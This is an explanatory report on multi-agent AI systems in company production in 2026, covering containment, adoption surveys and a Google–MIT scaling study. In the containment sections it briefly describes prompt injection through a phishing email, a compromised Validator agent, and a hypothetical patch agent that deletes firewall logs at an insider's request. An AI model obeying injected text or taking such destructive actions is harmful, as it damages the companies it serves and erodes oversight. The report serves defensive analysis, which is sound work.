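# Multi-agent AI systems in company production in 2026, and the problem of containing them

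## What is a multi-agent system, and what would it mean to contain one?

A multi-agent AI system is software in which two or more AI agents, each built around a language model, work together on a task through messages, shared data or a coordinating program. One agent might search a company's database while another writes code to analyse the results. By 2026 companies were running such systems in supply chains and financial services, among other fields. Containing one means keeping its agents' actions, and the effects of their errors, within set limits, and stopping any actions that cross them.

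### How one agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It can write a command to look up a customer's order, but it can't run the command. An agent combines a language model with a program, called the harness, that runs the model's commands, returns the results to it and prompts it for the next step. The functions the harness will run for the model are called the agent's tools. Hannah Moran of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025).

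*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent more formally. The agent has a model that reasons, a set of tool calls it can make, a memory, and a decision function π that maps the history of the work so far to the next action. In practice the model serves as π. The history h starts with only the task. The model reads h and selects an action, a = π(h), which is a call to some tool with particular settings. The environment, meaning the files, databases and websites outside the agent, returns an observation, o = E(a). The harness adds the pair (a, o) to the history, and the model uses the longer history to choose again. In the paper's example, an agent searches for "pandas", the search finds five files, and the agent chooses its next call based on that result. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the harness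 has to cut a history that grows too long.

This design has a weakness. The user's request, the company's instructions and the tools' results all reach the model as text in one history, and the model sometimes misjudges which parts are instructions and which are only information. Prompt injection is text in a document, message or web page that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a phishing email covertly aimed at the agent that monitors the inbox, which gets it to download malware.

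Because tool calls have real effects, developers often run an agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. Bad code in a well-built sandbox can ruin the files inside it and little else. But the sandbox doesn't catch errors in the results the agent is allowed to send out, such as a wrong number.

### What changes with several agents

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) defines a multi-agent system as one in which code coordinates several model instances, each with its own conversation context. Because their contexts are separate, each agent has only the information it has read itself or received from other agents.

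Anthropic gives the example of a customer support agent that needs some facts about an order. Working alone, it would pull more than 2,000 tokens of order history (a token is a word or a piece of one) into the context it is using to diagnose a technical fault. If a second agent does the lookup, the support agent receives only a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. But it never sees the order history, so if the summary is wrong, nothing in its context will reveal the error. Kim and colleagues describe the general problem as fragmentation, because agents must compress what they know into messages and some of it gets lost.

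An orchestrator is the agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A subagent is an agent that receives part of a task from another agent. A developer may define the subagents in advance, but some systems create them as needed while running.

Kim and colleagues describe an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents, and a system with only one is a single-agent system. E is the environment in which they all act. C is the communication topology, which specifies which agents can send messages to which others. Ω is the orchestration policy, which determines how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether an orchestrator may overrule a subagent, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when the work is finished.

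All the agents share E. Two agents with no link between them in C can still influence each other, because one can write a file that the other later reads. A diagram of who messages whom therefore doesn't show every path an error can take.

Kim and colleagues vary C and Ω to produce four standard arrangements. In the table, n is the number of agents and k is the maximum number of steps each may take.

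| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | How the system reaches a result | Model calls grow with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent reports to an aggregator; agents do not talk to each other | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them | n × k |
| Centralized | The orchestrator and each subagent | The orchestrator assigns work and reviews it over r rounds | r × n × k |
| Decentralized | Every agent and every other agent | The agents debate for d rounds and settle on a consensus | d × n × k |
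| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each subagent, plus some subagents directly | The orchestrator directs, and subagents also consult each other | r × n × k, plus the exchanges between subagents |

The arrangements differ in performance, by amounts that depend heavily on the task, and in how errors spread. When agents work independently, one agent's mistake goes straight into the final output but does not mislead the other agents. Under central control, the mistake goes first to the orchestrator, which may catch it or may base the next round of assignments on it. In a decentralized debate, every other agent reads the mistake in the following round. In a hybrid system, the orchestrator could catch the mistake, but the mistake can also spread through side channels that bypass the orchestrator.

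### The protocols that connect agents

Agents from different suppliers need agreed formats for using tools and for working with each other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, covers tools. An application that contains an agent opens a separate connection to each MCP server, and the server offers tools to call, data to read and ready-made prompts. A call is a short message that names a tool and supplies its inputs. A sample in the current specification, dated 28 July 2026, asks a tool named "search" for "otters". Under that version, each request carries the client's identity, and the tool's name is in the message header, so a gateway can route or refuse the call without reading the rest of the message. The protocol's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month by then, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's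 release announcement. Automated builds can download the same kit repeatedly, so the figure is a poor guide to how many companies use MCP, but it leaves little doubt that the protocol is widespread.

Agent2Agent, or A2A, covers work that one agent hands to another. Google launched it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open software. The first stable version came out on 12 March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks based on it (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). They can then check on a task or cancel it. The A2A specification includes a design principle called "opaque execution", which means that agents can cooperate without having to share their internal thoughts,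 plans or tools. This suits companies that do not want to expose their systems to one another, but the delegating agent may get a result with no account of how the other agent produced it.

### An example: the enterprise assistant

*Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, a two-part Microsoft guide from October 2026, describes an assistant that answers business users' questions, which will be our example throughout. An orchestrator checks whether each request is in scope and delegates it to specialist agents, which query company data through tools, run code in sandboxes and consult confidential internal knowledge. The assistant may use that knowledge to inform an answer but must not expose it directly. Some jobs take longer than a single reply, and users expect to see progress and to be able to cancel the work itself. Microsoft generalized the example from several customers'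 systems and left out their details. It also sells the hosting service those systems run on, so the example illustrates a common design well but isn't evidence of how well the design works.

Suppose a sales manager asks why returns of a folding chair rose last quarter and what they will cost next year. The company's application authenticates the manager and sends the question to the orchestrator. The orchestrator determines that the question is in scope (it would have rejected one about a colleague's salary) and divides the work among specialists. A data specialist queries the sales database, reads several thousand rows and sends back monthly totals. A knowledge specialist searches internal documents and finds a confidential audit that blames a supplier's hinge. It reports the cause but withholds the audit. A code specialist takes the monthly totals, writes a small forecasting program and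 runs it in a sandbox. The manager also wants the forecast for every sales region, which will take forty minutes, so the code specialist starts a background job while the orchestrator writes a first answer.

Suppose the sales table stopped updating in May and the data specialist leaves this out of its summary. The code specialist does correct arithmetic on outdated totals. The orchestrator turns the result into a confident paragraph, and the background job repeats the error for each region. If the manager notices and closes the chat window, the job may well keep running. Every agent has used only the data and tools it had permission to use.

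### Containment and blast radius

The blast radius of a fault is everything that one faulty or compromised agent can affect before someone or something stops it. In the example, it includes the written answer, the forecasts for all the regions, and any order the manager has placed based on those forecasts.

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured a blast radius of this kind on a smart-home service built for the test. A planning agent issued a device schedule once at the start. An assistant agent read the schedule and then answered a user's request about every two seconds, with a shared memory linking one turn to the next. About a third of the requests switched a lamp. A separate automation agent ran two other devices and never read the schedule. The experimenters corrupted one entry in the schedule and raised the alarm 15 seconds after the assistant began serving. By then,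 in the median run, the bad entry had influenced 15 of 81 tasks, and 7 lamp commands that depended on it had gone out. Another 13 would follow if nobody intervened. The automation agent was never affected. Because the fault was deliberate and the service small, the numbers don't measure how often this happens in companies, but the experiment does show how the fault spread. It reached whatever had read the bad data, without any downstream agent exceeding its permissions.

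Containment concerns what happens when an agent tries to do something wrong despite its training, or acts in good faith on bad information. This is a different aim from training the model to follow instructions faithfully, refuse harmful requests and resist injected text, which makes an agent less likely to try. Anthropic, itself a model developer, explains in *Trustworthy agents* that an agent's behaviour depends on the model, the harness, the tools and the environment together, and that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a research survey by Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), finds much recent work converging on the view that the structure of a system should enforce its boundaries, because instructions in a prompt are too weak to do so.

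*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) gives evidence that an agent's judgement can fail without leading to an unauthorized action. The experimenters compromised a Validator agent in a pipeline where a boundary separate from the models' judgement decided whether each action was authorized. With that boundary switched on, no unauthorized action went through in any trial, whatever the Validator concluded. The experiment still has to be repeated with more models and with mixed sets of agents.

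A boundary of this sort cannot help when the harmful action is permitted. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives an agent that installs software patches broad write access to its devices. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. A more suspicious model might have refused, but narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion even if the model had attempted it.

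Containment involves three kinds of work, done at different times. Before the agents start, the company limits their authority. The data specialist, for example, can read the sales tables but not change them. While the agents run, a person or program must be able to see what they are doing, which requires a record of their tool calls and the messages between them. When a fault appears, the company must be able to stop it by cancelling tasks, withdrawing credentials or holding back results that other agents have not yet used. Only the limits on authority still work when nobody is monitoring the agents. Stopping a fault depends on monitoring, because nobody can cancel just the jobs that used the stale totals without knowing which jobs those were.

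All of this applies to a single agent too, but three features of multi-agent systems make containment harder. The first is delegation. The manager gave a question to the orchestrator, which gave parts of it to specialists, and each handoff also passed on the authority to act. The second is parallel action, since a specialist can be using a result while another part of the system is still discovering that it is wrong. The third is shared tools and data, through which agents can pass on each other's mistakes even if they never exchange a message.

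## How many companies run several agents together in production?

Surveys from 2026 found AI agents at a large share of big companies, but few of the surveys asked whether the agents worked together. The company whose assistant answered the question about folding chairs has an orchestrator that delegates to specialist agents, while another company might have a single agent that reads invoices and enters them in the accounts. Most surveys would count both as using agents, so anyone who wants to know how many companies resemble the first has to infer it from answers to related questions.

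### From research frameworks to managed platforms

Many developers first encountered multi-agent systems as research code. AutoGen, an open-source framework that Microsoft researchers released in 2023, let a programmer define several agents that exchange messages, such as one that writes code and another that runs it and reports the errors. The framework handled the messaging, but a company using such a system in production still had to host the agents, give them credentials, record what they did and restart them when they failed, most of which a demonstration doesn't require.

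Common protocols followed, MCP in November 2024 and A2A in April 2025, and suppliers began selling the missing parts as a service. Databricks, which hosts and analyses other companies' data, launched a set of ready-made agents called Agent Bricks in June 2025. In July it added Supervisor Agent, which directs other agents and tools. By October, according to Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026), Supervisor Agent accounted for 37% of Agent Bricks usage, ahead of an agent that turns documents into tables.

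By the summer of 2026, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Salesforce all had agent platforms on the market. They compete largely over the control plane. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, describes it as the layer that determines which agents exist, what each may access and who is responsible for them. In Amazon's product, for example, the control plane creates and manages the environments in which agents run.

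The models are no longer the main obstacle. Agents can now run for hours, days or even months, according to Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), the research firm's summary of a longer report. OpenAI has run an internal software development workflow for months with little intervention. But OpenAI develops the AI it uses, so its experience is a poor guide to what an insurer or a retailer is running.

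### Companies that use agents of any kind

The best-documented adoption figures come from the consultancy McKinsey. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026, and weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP. They asked how far each respondent's organization was using AI agents in each of eleven business functions, with answers ranging from no use, through experimenting and piloting, to scaling. They defined an agent as a system based on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) that acts in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on its own.

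At organizations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents reported scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% in 2025. At smaller organizations, the share stayed flat at 22%, and another 41% reported not using agents. The large-company figure is based on 595 respondents. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four points either way, so the 13-point rise is probably more than noise.

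One function is enough to count toward the 40%, so it is easy to read too much into that figure. No single function exceeded 12% across all respondents, and the highest shares were in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. The percentages are also shares of respondents rather than companies, and several respondents may work for the same company. Small companies vastly outnumber large ones, so a count of companies would be much closer to 22% than to 40%.

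The definition doesn't require a second agent, so the company with the invoice agent and the one with the orchestrator could both truthfully report that they are scaling agents. The survey therefore gives only a rough upper limit on how many companies run multi-agent systems.

Forrester is one of the few sources to single out multi-agent systems. Three-quarters of enterprise leaders told the firm that they were adopting agentic AI, but only "a small minority" had it in meaningful production beyond "agentish" chatbots, and scaled multi-agent systems were "rarer still". The full report came out on 29 May 2026, according to Ensono, an IT services company that distributes it. Forrester drew on its own survey data and on conversations with the architects who build these systems, but its summary gives no figure for either group. Its claims about production use are therefore informed judgements,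 though fairly credible ones, because Forrester sells advice on agents and has little to gain by understating their use.

Forrester gives three reasons for the gap. Most companies can't make a financial case for production use beyond narrow efficiency gains. They also argue over whether to buy agents inside existing software, hire an integrator or build their own. And they have to log every autonomous action in a form that would satisfy an auditor, which Forrester considers too expensive for now.

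A company can have many agents without having a multi-agent system. Sreenivasa Patibandla of Alcon, a medical device company, recalled in an article by Salesforce that business and IT staff had all built their own agents, ending up with "900-plus agents built in silos". A survey that counts agents would place Alcon among the leaders, even though no orchestrator connected its agents. They may still have read and written some of the same company data. If so, Alcon had part of the containment problem without having set out to build a multi-agent system.

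### The 327% growth figure

Databricks reported that use of multi-agent systems on its platform grew by 327% in four months. The platform has more than 20,000 organizations as customers, including over 60% of the Fortune 500. The growth figure comes from usage logs, so unlike a survey, it doesn't depend on companies describing their own use accurately.

The 327%, however, is the growth in use of one product, Supervisor Agent, between July 2025, when Databricks launched it, and October. Almost any product that survives its launch grows quickly from its first month. Databricks generally measures use by counting active customers. Growth of 327% means that the October count was 4.27 times the July count, but the report does not give the July count. The percentage would fit 50 customers in July and about 214 in October, roughly 1% of the customer base, or 1,000 in July and 4,270 in October, about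 21%. Some of the growth may also have come from companies that moved their own existing orchestrators to the new product.

SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) added to the confusion by reporting that only 19% of "audited organizations" had deployed agents at scale, as though Databricks had found this among its customers. Databricks had taken the figure from a report by *MIT Technology Review*, where it was the share of organizations that had deployed agents at all, mostly to a limited extent. The SiliconANGLE article did rightly warn that the data could not be projected to enterprises as a whole.

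The same difficulty affects Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index*, which found that the average number of agents per business grew by 119% in the first half of 2025. Salesforce included only businesses that had agents active in production in every month of that period, so companies that never started, or that tried agents and gave up, did not lower the average.

### VentureBeat's monthly surveys

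The technology news outlet VentureBeat runs a monthly survey on agent orchestration that comes closest to asking about multi-agent systems directly. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reported results from 107 enterprises on 20 August. The respondents build or manage such systems, and include software engineers, product managers and directors of data and AI. They estimated how much of what their company runs is "true orchestration" rather than basic assistants.

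Only 2% put the share above three-quarters, while 14% put it between 51% and 75%, 47% between 26% and 50%, 35% between 1% and 25%, and 3% below 1%. Taking the middle of each band gives an average of about a third, but the actual average could be anywhere between 21% and 45%, depending on where the answers fall within the bands. The average also gives every company equal weight, regardless of how many systems it has.

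So nearly every company in the sample believed it had at least some true orchestration. That is hard to reconcile with Forrester's account, probably partly because the term is ambiguous. Plumb describes one band as "complex, multi-agent pipelines" but discusses the whole scale under the heading of multi-step agents. One agent can carry out many steps, so a respondent with a capable single agent could reasonably have counted it as orchestration.

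In earlier surveys from the same VentureBeat programme, 71% of organizations said that no more than a quarter of their agents could complete multi-step work on their own, according to Okoone's *Enterprises adopted AI agents prematurely without the necessary governance controls in place*. The comparable share in Plumb's figures is 38%. A change in respondents or question wording is the more likely explanation, because samples of about a hundred seldom differ by 33 points by chance, and few companies could have rebuilt so much software between surveys. VentureBeat acknowledged in *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* that its June samples, with 101 respondents on orchestration, were self-selected and that readers should treat some findings as directional.

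The platform figures show how much the samples can change. Plumb found Microsoft's tools at 70% of companies and OpenAI's at 68%, probably in the July wave. In the August wave, which had 169 qualified respondents, Marshall counted Microsoft at 31 of 168 companies (18%) and OpenAI at 75 (45%). Companies don't abandon a major supplier on that scale within weeks, and Marshall attributes the changes in the leading platform to changes in the sample and treats the August vendor figures as a snapshot.

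This should make readers cautious about trends that VentureBeat reports elsewhere. In its parallel survey on agent reliability, the share of companies that let some production changes through on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, interpreted the fall as growing hesitancy. That may be right, but a change in respondents could produce a similar fall. The figure also combines companies that already do this with companies that only plan to.

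The number of platforms is a little more informative. In Plumb's August article, the median company ran three orchestration platforms at once, and just 15% ran only one. About two-thirds planned to change platforms within a year, so many of these installations were unsettled. Running three platforms doesn't necessarily mean running three cooperating agents, because the platforms may serve unrelated departments.

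In the October wave of the survey, 47% of respondents' companies had replaced the model inside a production AI system in the past year while keeping the application around it, according to *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026). At least that share therefore had an AI system in production, though it could have been a chatbot. Of the companies that swapped models, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 45% either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model. Swapping models probably takes more work in multi-agent systems, because an orchestrator with several specialists has several sets of prompts and tools to retest, but the survey did not separate these systems from others.

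Thirty per cent of Plumb's respondents controlled their agents' spending with caps or throttling built into their platform, 25% had built a gateway to intercept runaway agents, and about a quarter sent heavy work to cheaper models. The remaining 21%, or some 22 companies, only checked logs and other records afterwards, so they couldn't stop an agent's spending in real time. The true share that couldn't do so may be higher, because using a cheaper model slows spending but doesn't stop it. Company size made little difference. Eighteen per cent of companies with 10,000 or more employees relied on records alone, compared with 23% of smaller ones.

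A spending cap is a crude form of containment. The forty-minute forecasting job in the folding-chair example might cost very little and still send outdated totals to every sales region.

### Why the figures diverge

Two surveys by companies that sell agent technology appear to conflict. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* found that 57% of organizations use agents for multi-stage workflows, and that 16% use them for processes that span several teams or functions. Camunda's *State of Agentic Orchestration and Automation 2026* found more modest use. In 80% of organizations, most agents are chatbots or assistants that summarize or answer questions, and 48% of organizations run their agents in silos.

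Anthropic's 57% and Camunda's 80% can both be right, because the same company can count toward both. An insurer, for example, might have one agent that takes a claim through five stages and thirty others that only answer questions. It might also have no multi-agent system, if the claims agent handles all five stages alone. Deloitte explicitly distinguishes single-purpose agents, which can already carry out multiple steps autonomously, from multi-agent systems, which go further and for which many companies' technology could be far from mature.

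Much of the disagreement between the headline numbers disappears once one asks what a company had to do to be counted.

| Source | Whom it covers | What was enough to be counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | Enterprise leaders, report of May 2026 | Saying that the company is adopting agentic AI | About 75% |
| Anthropic | Over 500 technical leaders | Using agents for a workflow with several stages | 57% |
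| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people in 97 countries, May to June 2026 | Scaling agents in one business function | 40% at large organizations, 22% at smaller ones |
| Plumb | 107 enterprises, published August 2026 | Judging more than half of one's systems to be true orchestration | 16% |
| Databricks | Its own customers, July to October 2025 | Active use of Supervisor Agent | 327% growth from an unpublished base |

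The shares fall as the condition gets stricter, as one would expect if the surveys were roughly consistent with each other. This order is only suggestive, because the samples also differ. People who build agents are more likely than others to answer a survey about agents, and technical leaders will know of projects that a finance director has not heard of.

A survey sponsor's commercial interests can favor either high or low adoption figures. Databricks, Salesforce and Anthropic benefit if customers believe their own competitors are already adopting agents. Camunda sells orchestration software, so it benefits when companies learn that their agents don't work together. These interests don't make the numbers false, but they affect which questions a sponsor asks and which answers it puts in the headline.

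Studies of how production agents are built, such as the Berkeley-led one, can't show what share of companies run several agents together in production, because they cover only teams that already have agents.

### What range the evidence allows

A reasonable estimate is that about 5% to 40% of large companies have at least one multi-agent system in production. The upper figure is the share of McKinsey's large-company respondents who reported scaling agents of any kind. The lower figure is much less certain. Computer Weekly's *Camunda CEO* cites an estimate from the research firm Gartner that about 17% of businesses have deployed agents, and adds that the real figure could be as low as 5%. Those numbers also cover single agents and businesses of every size, but 5% remains the lower limit here because large companies are ahead of the rest. For smaller companies, the range is from almost none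 to about 22%.

The lower half of each range looks more likely for systems like the enterprise assistant, which a company has deliberately built around an orchestrator and opened to real users. Forrester's architects and Camunda's respondents both suggest this. The figure for such systems working across many departments is probably in single digits, even at large companies.

The share of large companies that run several agents together could be in the upper half of the range if coding agents that create subagents count. In McKinsey's survey, 31% of respondents at large organizations reported scaling software coding agents. These agents may create subagents as they work, even if no one at the company thinks of them as multi-agent systems.

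## Why use several agents instead of one, and does it pay?

Companies split work among agents mainly to finish it faster, to give each agent narrower instructions and tools, to keep long jobs from overflowing one model's context, to restrict access to sensitive data, and to have one agent check another's work. Whether this improves results depends heavily on the task. In a controlled comparison by researchers at Google and MIT, teams of agents did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis and up to 70% worse on step-by-step planning. There is much less evidence about profits, and most of it comes from companies describing their own projects.

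### The reasons companies give

Parallel work saves time when the parts of a job don't depend on one another. In the folding-chair example, the data specialist and the knowledge specialist can search at the same time. The code specialist has to wait, because its forecast needs the monthly totals.

Narrower instructions should reduce mistakes. A single agent that handled every part of the manager's question would need a long prompt and many tools, which would give it more chances to pick the wrong tool. The data specialist needs only a few database tools and some notes on how the company defines a return. The company can also test or replace the specialist without changing the other agents.

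The context limit matters most when the source material is long. A specialist agent can read a hundred-page report and pass on a one-paragraph summary, but the summary may be faulty, which is also a risk in Anthropic's order-history example.

Separate agents can also keep data apart. If one agent had handled the manager's whole question, the confidential audit would have been in its context while it wrote the answer, and the company would have had to trust the model not to quote the audit. A bank or a hospital might accept a slower and more expensive system to get this separation, even if the system were no more accurate.

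A reviewing agent starts without the reasoning that led the first agent to its answer, so it may notice a mistake that the first agent would repeat. But if both run on the same model, they may miss the same kinds of mistakes.

### What DBS, Duke Energy and Amazon have built

DBS, Southeast Asia's largest bank by assets, uses a chain of roughly 70 to 80 agents to draft credit memos, the documents it uses to approve loans to large companies. Nimish Panchmatia, the bank's chief data and transformation officer, described the system in Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own*. A relationship manager used to spend days on a client's 120-page annual report, a sustainability report of similar length, the accounts and industry analysis. The agents now combine this material with news and the bank's own notes in a standard format. The manager then questions the draft through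 a chat window and asks for evidence. The bank's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, told The Business Times in an interview republished by DBS that the credit manager still makes the final decision.

The memo suits a team of agents because they can read different documents at the same time. The number of agents is less informative than it sounds. For example, finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* describes agents that perform more than 70 tasks, which a developer could assign to 70 agents or to ten.

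According to DBS, credit memos and related work can take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, and the bank aims to cut that time by at least 30%. For a manager at the 40% level, a 30% cut would free about 12% of the working week. DBS set this target as it expanded the system from a pilot of 150 employees to about 1,500. Even if the bank meets it, that wouldn't show that 70 agents do better than one agent with the same documents, because the comparison is with bankers who lacked the system.

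*Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Duke Energy, a US electricity utility, uses agents to coordinate engineering simulations for grid planning, while engineers review the results and make the decisions. Lorica relied on an announcement by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which was launching a program that offers utilities its own managed agents for interconnection studies (Targeted News Service, 17 September 2026). These studies examine whether the grid can take a new power plant or large customer.

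Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reported that Duke and the grid operator PJM were finding success with AI in parts of the connection process. The report is encouraging but too general to show what the agents contributed. Duke had also worked with AWS earlier to make its grid-planning software faster and cheaper to run, which may explain part of any speed-up. Lorica warns that most published results of this kind come from vendors or from the companies themselves.

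Amazon has described in more detail a project that was unusually easy to divide among agents. In November 2026 it released AWS Emulator, which imitates Amazon's cloud services on a developer's own machine. Thousands of agents wrote all the code, and no person reviewed it, according to *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026). The agents first wrote tests and revised them until they passed against the real cloud. They then wrote an imitation of each service that had to pass the same tests. An early version of one service took 15 minutes and most of the others took a weekend, but turning them into a dependable product took much longer.

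Agents can build the emulator's many services separately, and the real cloud supplies the right answer to every test. Few business tasks have either advantage. DBS has no reference copy of a correct credit memo, so it needs a banker to judge the draft.

### The Google and MIT study

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with the four multi-agent arrangements described earlier: independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, for 180 configurations. Two more benchmarks added 80 configurations, for a total of 260. These used only eight models because Anthropic had withdrawn one.

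Every configuration had the same prompts and tools. The experimenters also matched the total number of steps, so each agent in a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone. Without this control, a team might win simply because it used more computing power.

The table shows how often a single agent succeeded, averaged across models, and the relative change in that rate with a team. On financial analysis, for example, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1% under central control, a gain of 28 percentage points, or 80.8%.

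| Benchmark | Kind of task | One agent | Centralized team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolving reported software issues | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
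| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Decentralized teams did best on web browsing (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all benchmarks and team arrangements, the average change was −0.3%, so a company that used teams for everything would gain nothing on average and do badly on some tasks.

The recorded runs help explain the extremes. On financial questions, a single agent searched one source after another in little depth. In a centralized team, one agent studied regulation and news, another company filings, and a third the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

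One of the Minecraft tasks was to make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall in three turns. The team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do. The messages between them used up steps that the team needed for the work.

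Difficulty alone doesn't explain the contrast. On a complexity scale from 0 to 1, Kim and colleagues scored the financial tasks 0.41 and the Minecraft tasks 0.42. The tasks differed in how much each step depended on the one before.

The software result is compatible with Amazon's experience because the tasks are different. A SWE-bench task is usually one repair in one codebase, where each attempt depends on what the last one revealed. The emulator was a large set of separate jobs.

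The study is a good test of two of the companies' reasons for using several agents, parallel work and checking. It provides little evidence about the context limit, because the average trial used only about 4,800 reasoning tokens, which any current model can hold easily. It didn't test specialist tools, because all the arrangements had the same tools, and the experimenters didn't try to keep data secret from any agent. The equal budgets also ruled out using more computing power to get an answer sooner, which a company may be willing to do.

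### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues found that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The number comes from a regression, a formula fitted to the results of all 260 configurations. Two of its terms determine the threshold:

0.040 × N − 0.236 × P × N

N is the number of agents, on a logarithmic scale, and P is a single agent's success rate on the task. Both are measured in standard deviations from their averages. Adding agents raises the predicted score only when 0.040 − 0.236 × P is above zero. This requires P to be below 0.17, which corresponds to an ordinary success rate of about 45%.

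The idea is plausible, since an agent that already gets most answers right leaves little for a team to fix, while the coordination overhead stays the same. The exact threshold is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%. The 0.236 is also uncertain, because results from the same benchmark resemble each other. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for this, they could report that term only as a directional pattern.

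They nevertheless call the saturation effect their most robust finding, because a single agent's success rate remains a significant predictor after the correction. But that coefficient is positive, which shows that systems score higher on tasks one agent already does well, not that extra agents help less on those tasks. A separate check on the software and command-line benchmarks is more persuasive. The 45% rule matched the outcome for 15 of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark, although each configuration was tested on only 20 tasks.

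The threshold has exceptions in both directions. A single agent succeeded on 62.9% of office tasks, but a decentralized team did slightly better. On command-line work, a single agent succeeded on only 34.4% of tasks, yet a centrally controlled team did worse. The threshold is therefore more useful as a reason to test a single agent first than as a rule for choosing between one agent and several.

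The models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well behind the best available by late 2026. Stronger models score above 45% on more tasks, so if the pattern holds, fewer short tasks should now benefit from a team. But companies also give stronger models longer jobs, and a single agent may fail at those often enough that a team could still help.

The formula as a whole predicts success rates poorly. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in configurations it wasn't fitted to. A simpler version with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures add very little. The formula is better at ranking arrangements, and picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a rule based on capability alone. Those configurations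 came from the same six benchmarks, so the 87% may not hold for a company with a different kind of task.

### Coordination overhead and errors

Kim and colleagues measured coordination overhead in turns, exchanges in which a model reasons and responds. A centralized team took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, an overhead of 285%.

| Arrangement | Average success | Turns per task | Overhead | Success per token, relative to one agent | Trace-level error amplification |
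|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 0.63 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 0.35 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 0.32 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 0.20 | 5.1 |

Turns grow faster than the number of agents. The fitted curve is T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents, and it gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The curve describes small teams, most of which talk among themselves, so it makes little sense to extend it to a system like DBS's if most of its agents only hand work to the next stage. For a chain of 70 agents, it would give more than 4,000 turns.

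The 17.2 and 4.4 in the table's last column are Kim and colleagues' estimates, based on the run records, of how much extra work came from failures between agents. They are not ratios of wrong answers. The differences in failed tasks are small. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and a single agent 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.18. For centralized teams the ratio was about 1.01.

Error amplification also wasn't a significant predictor of success in the regression, either alone (p = 0.66) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.33). It was significant in combination with a single agent's success rate (p = 0.022), but not after correction for testing many predictors. The regression was unlikely to settle the question because each arrangement had a single error-amplification value for all six benchmarks. The measure therefore took only five values, which made its effect hard to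 separate from other differences between arrangements.

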